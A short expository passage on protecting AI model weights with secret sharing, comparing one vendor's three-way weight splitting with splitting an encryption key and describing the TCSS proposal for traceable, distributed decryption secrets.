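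Vendors and researchers have proposed splitting the model weights themselves. private.me sells software that splits them into three pieces, stores the pieces with three cloud providers and needs any two to rebuild the model. The company gives banks and hospitals as examples of possible users. The sample code in its documentation collects two pieces and returns the complete, readable weights to one program, so the split protects the weights only until someone loads the model. Splitting the weights also takes far more storage than splitting their encryption key. For perfect secrecy, each piece has to be at least as large as the original, so three pieces of a 2-terabyte model take up at least 6 terabytes, while three shares of its encryption key take up 96 bytes.

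A research proposal called TCSS would divide a model's decryption secret among several administrative domains, with no single party dealing out the shares. According to *TCSS*, a summary on the consultancy OwnYourAI's site, anyone could also identify the parties who had illicitly combined their shares, even if investigators found only a device containing the rebuilt secret. MPC wallets usually lack this kind of public attribution. It could deter insiders at a developer's partners, but it would not recover stolen weights.
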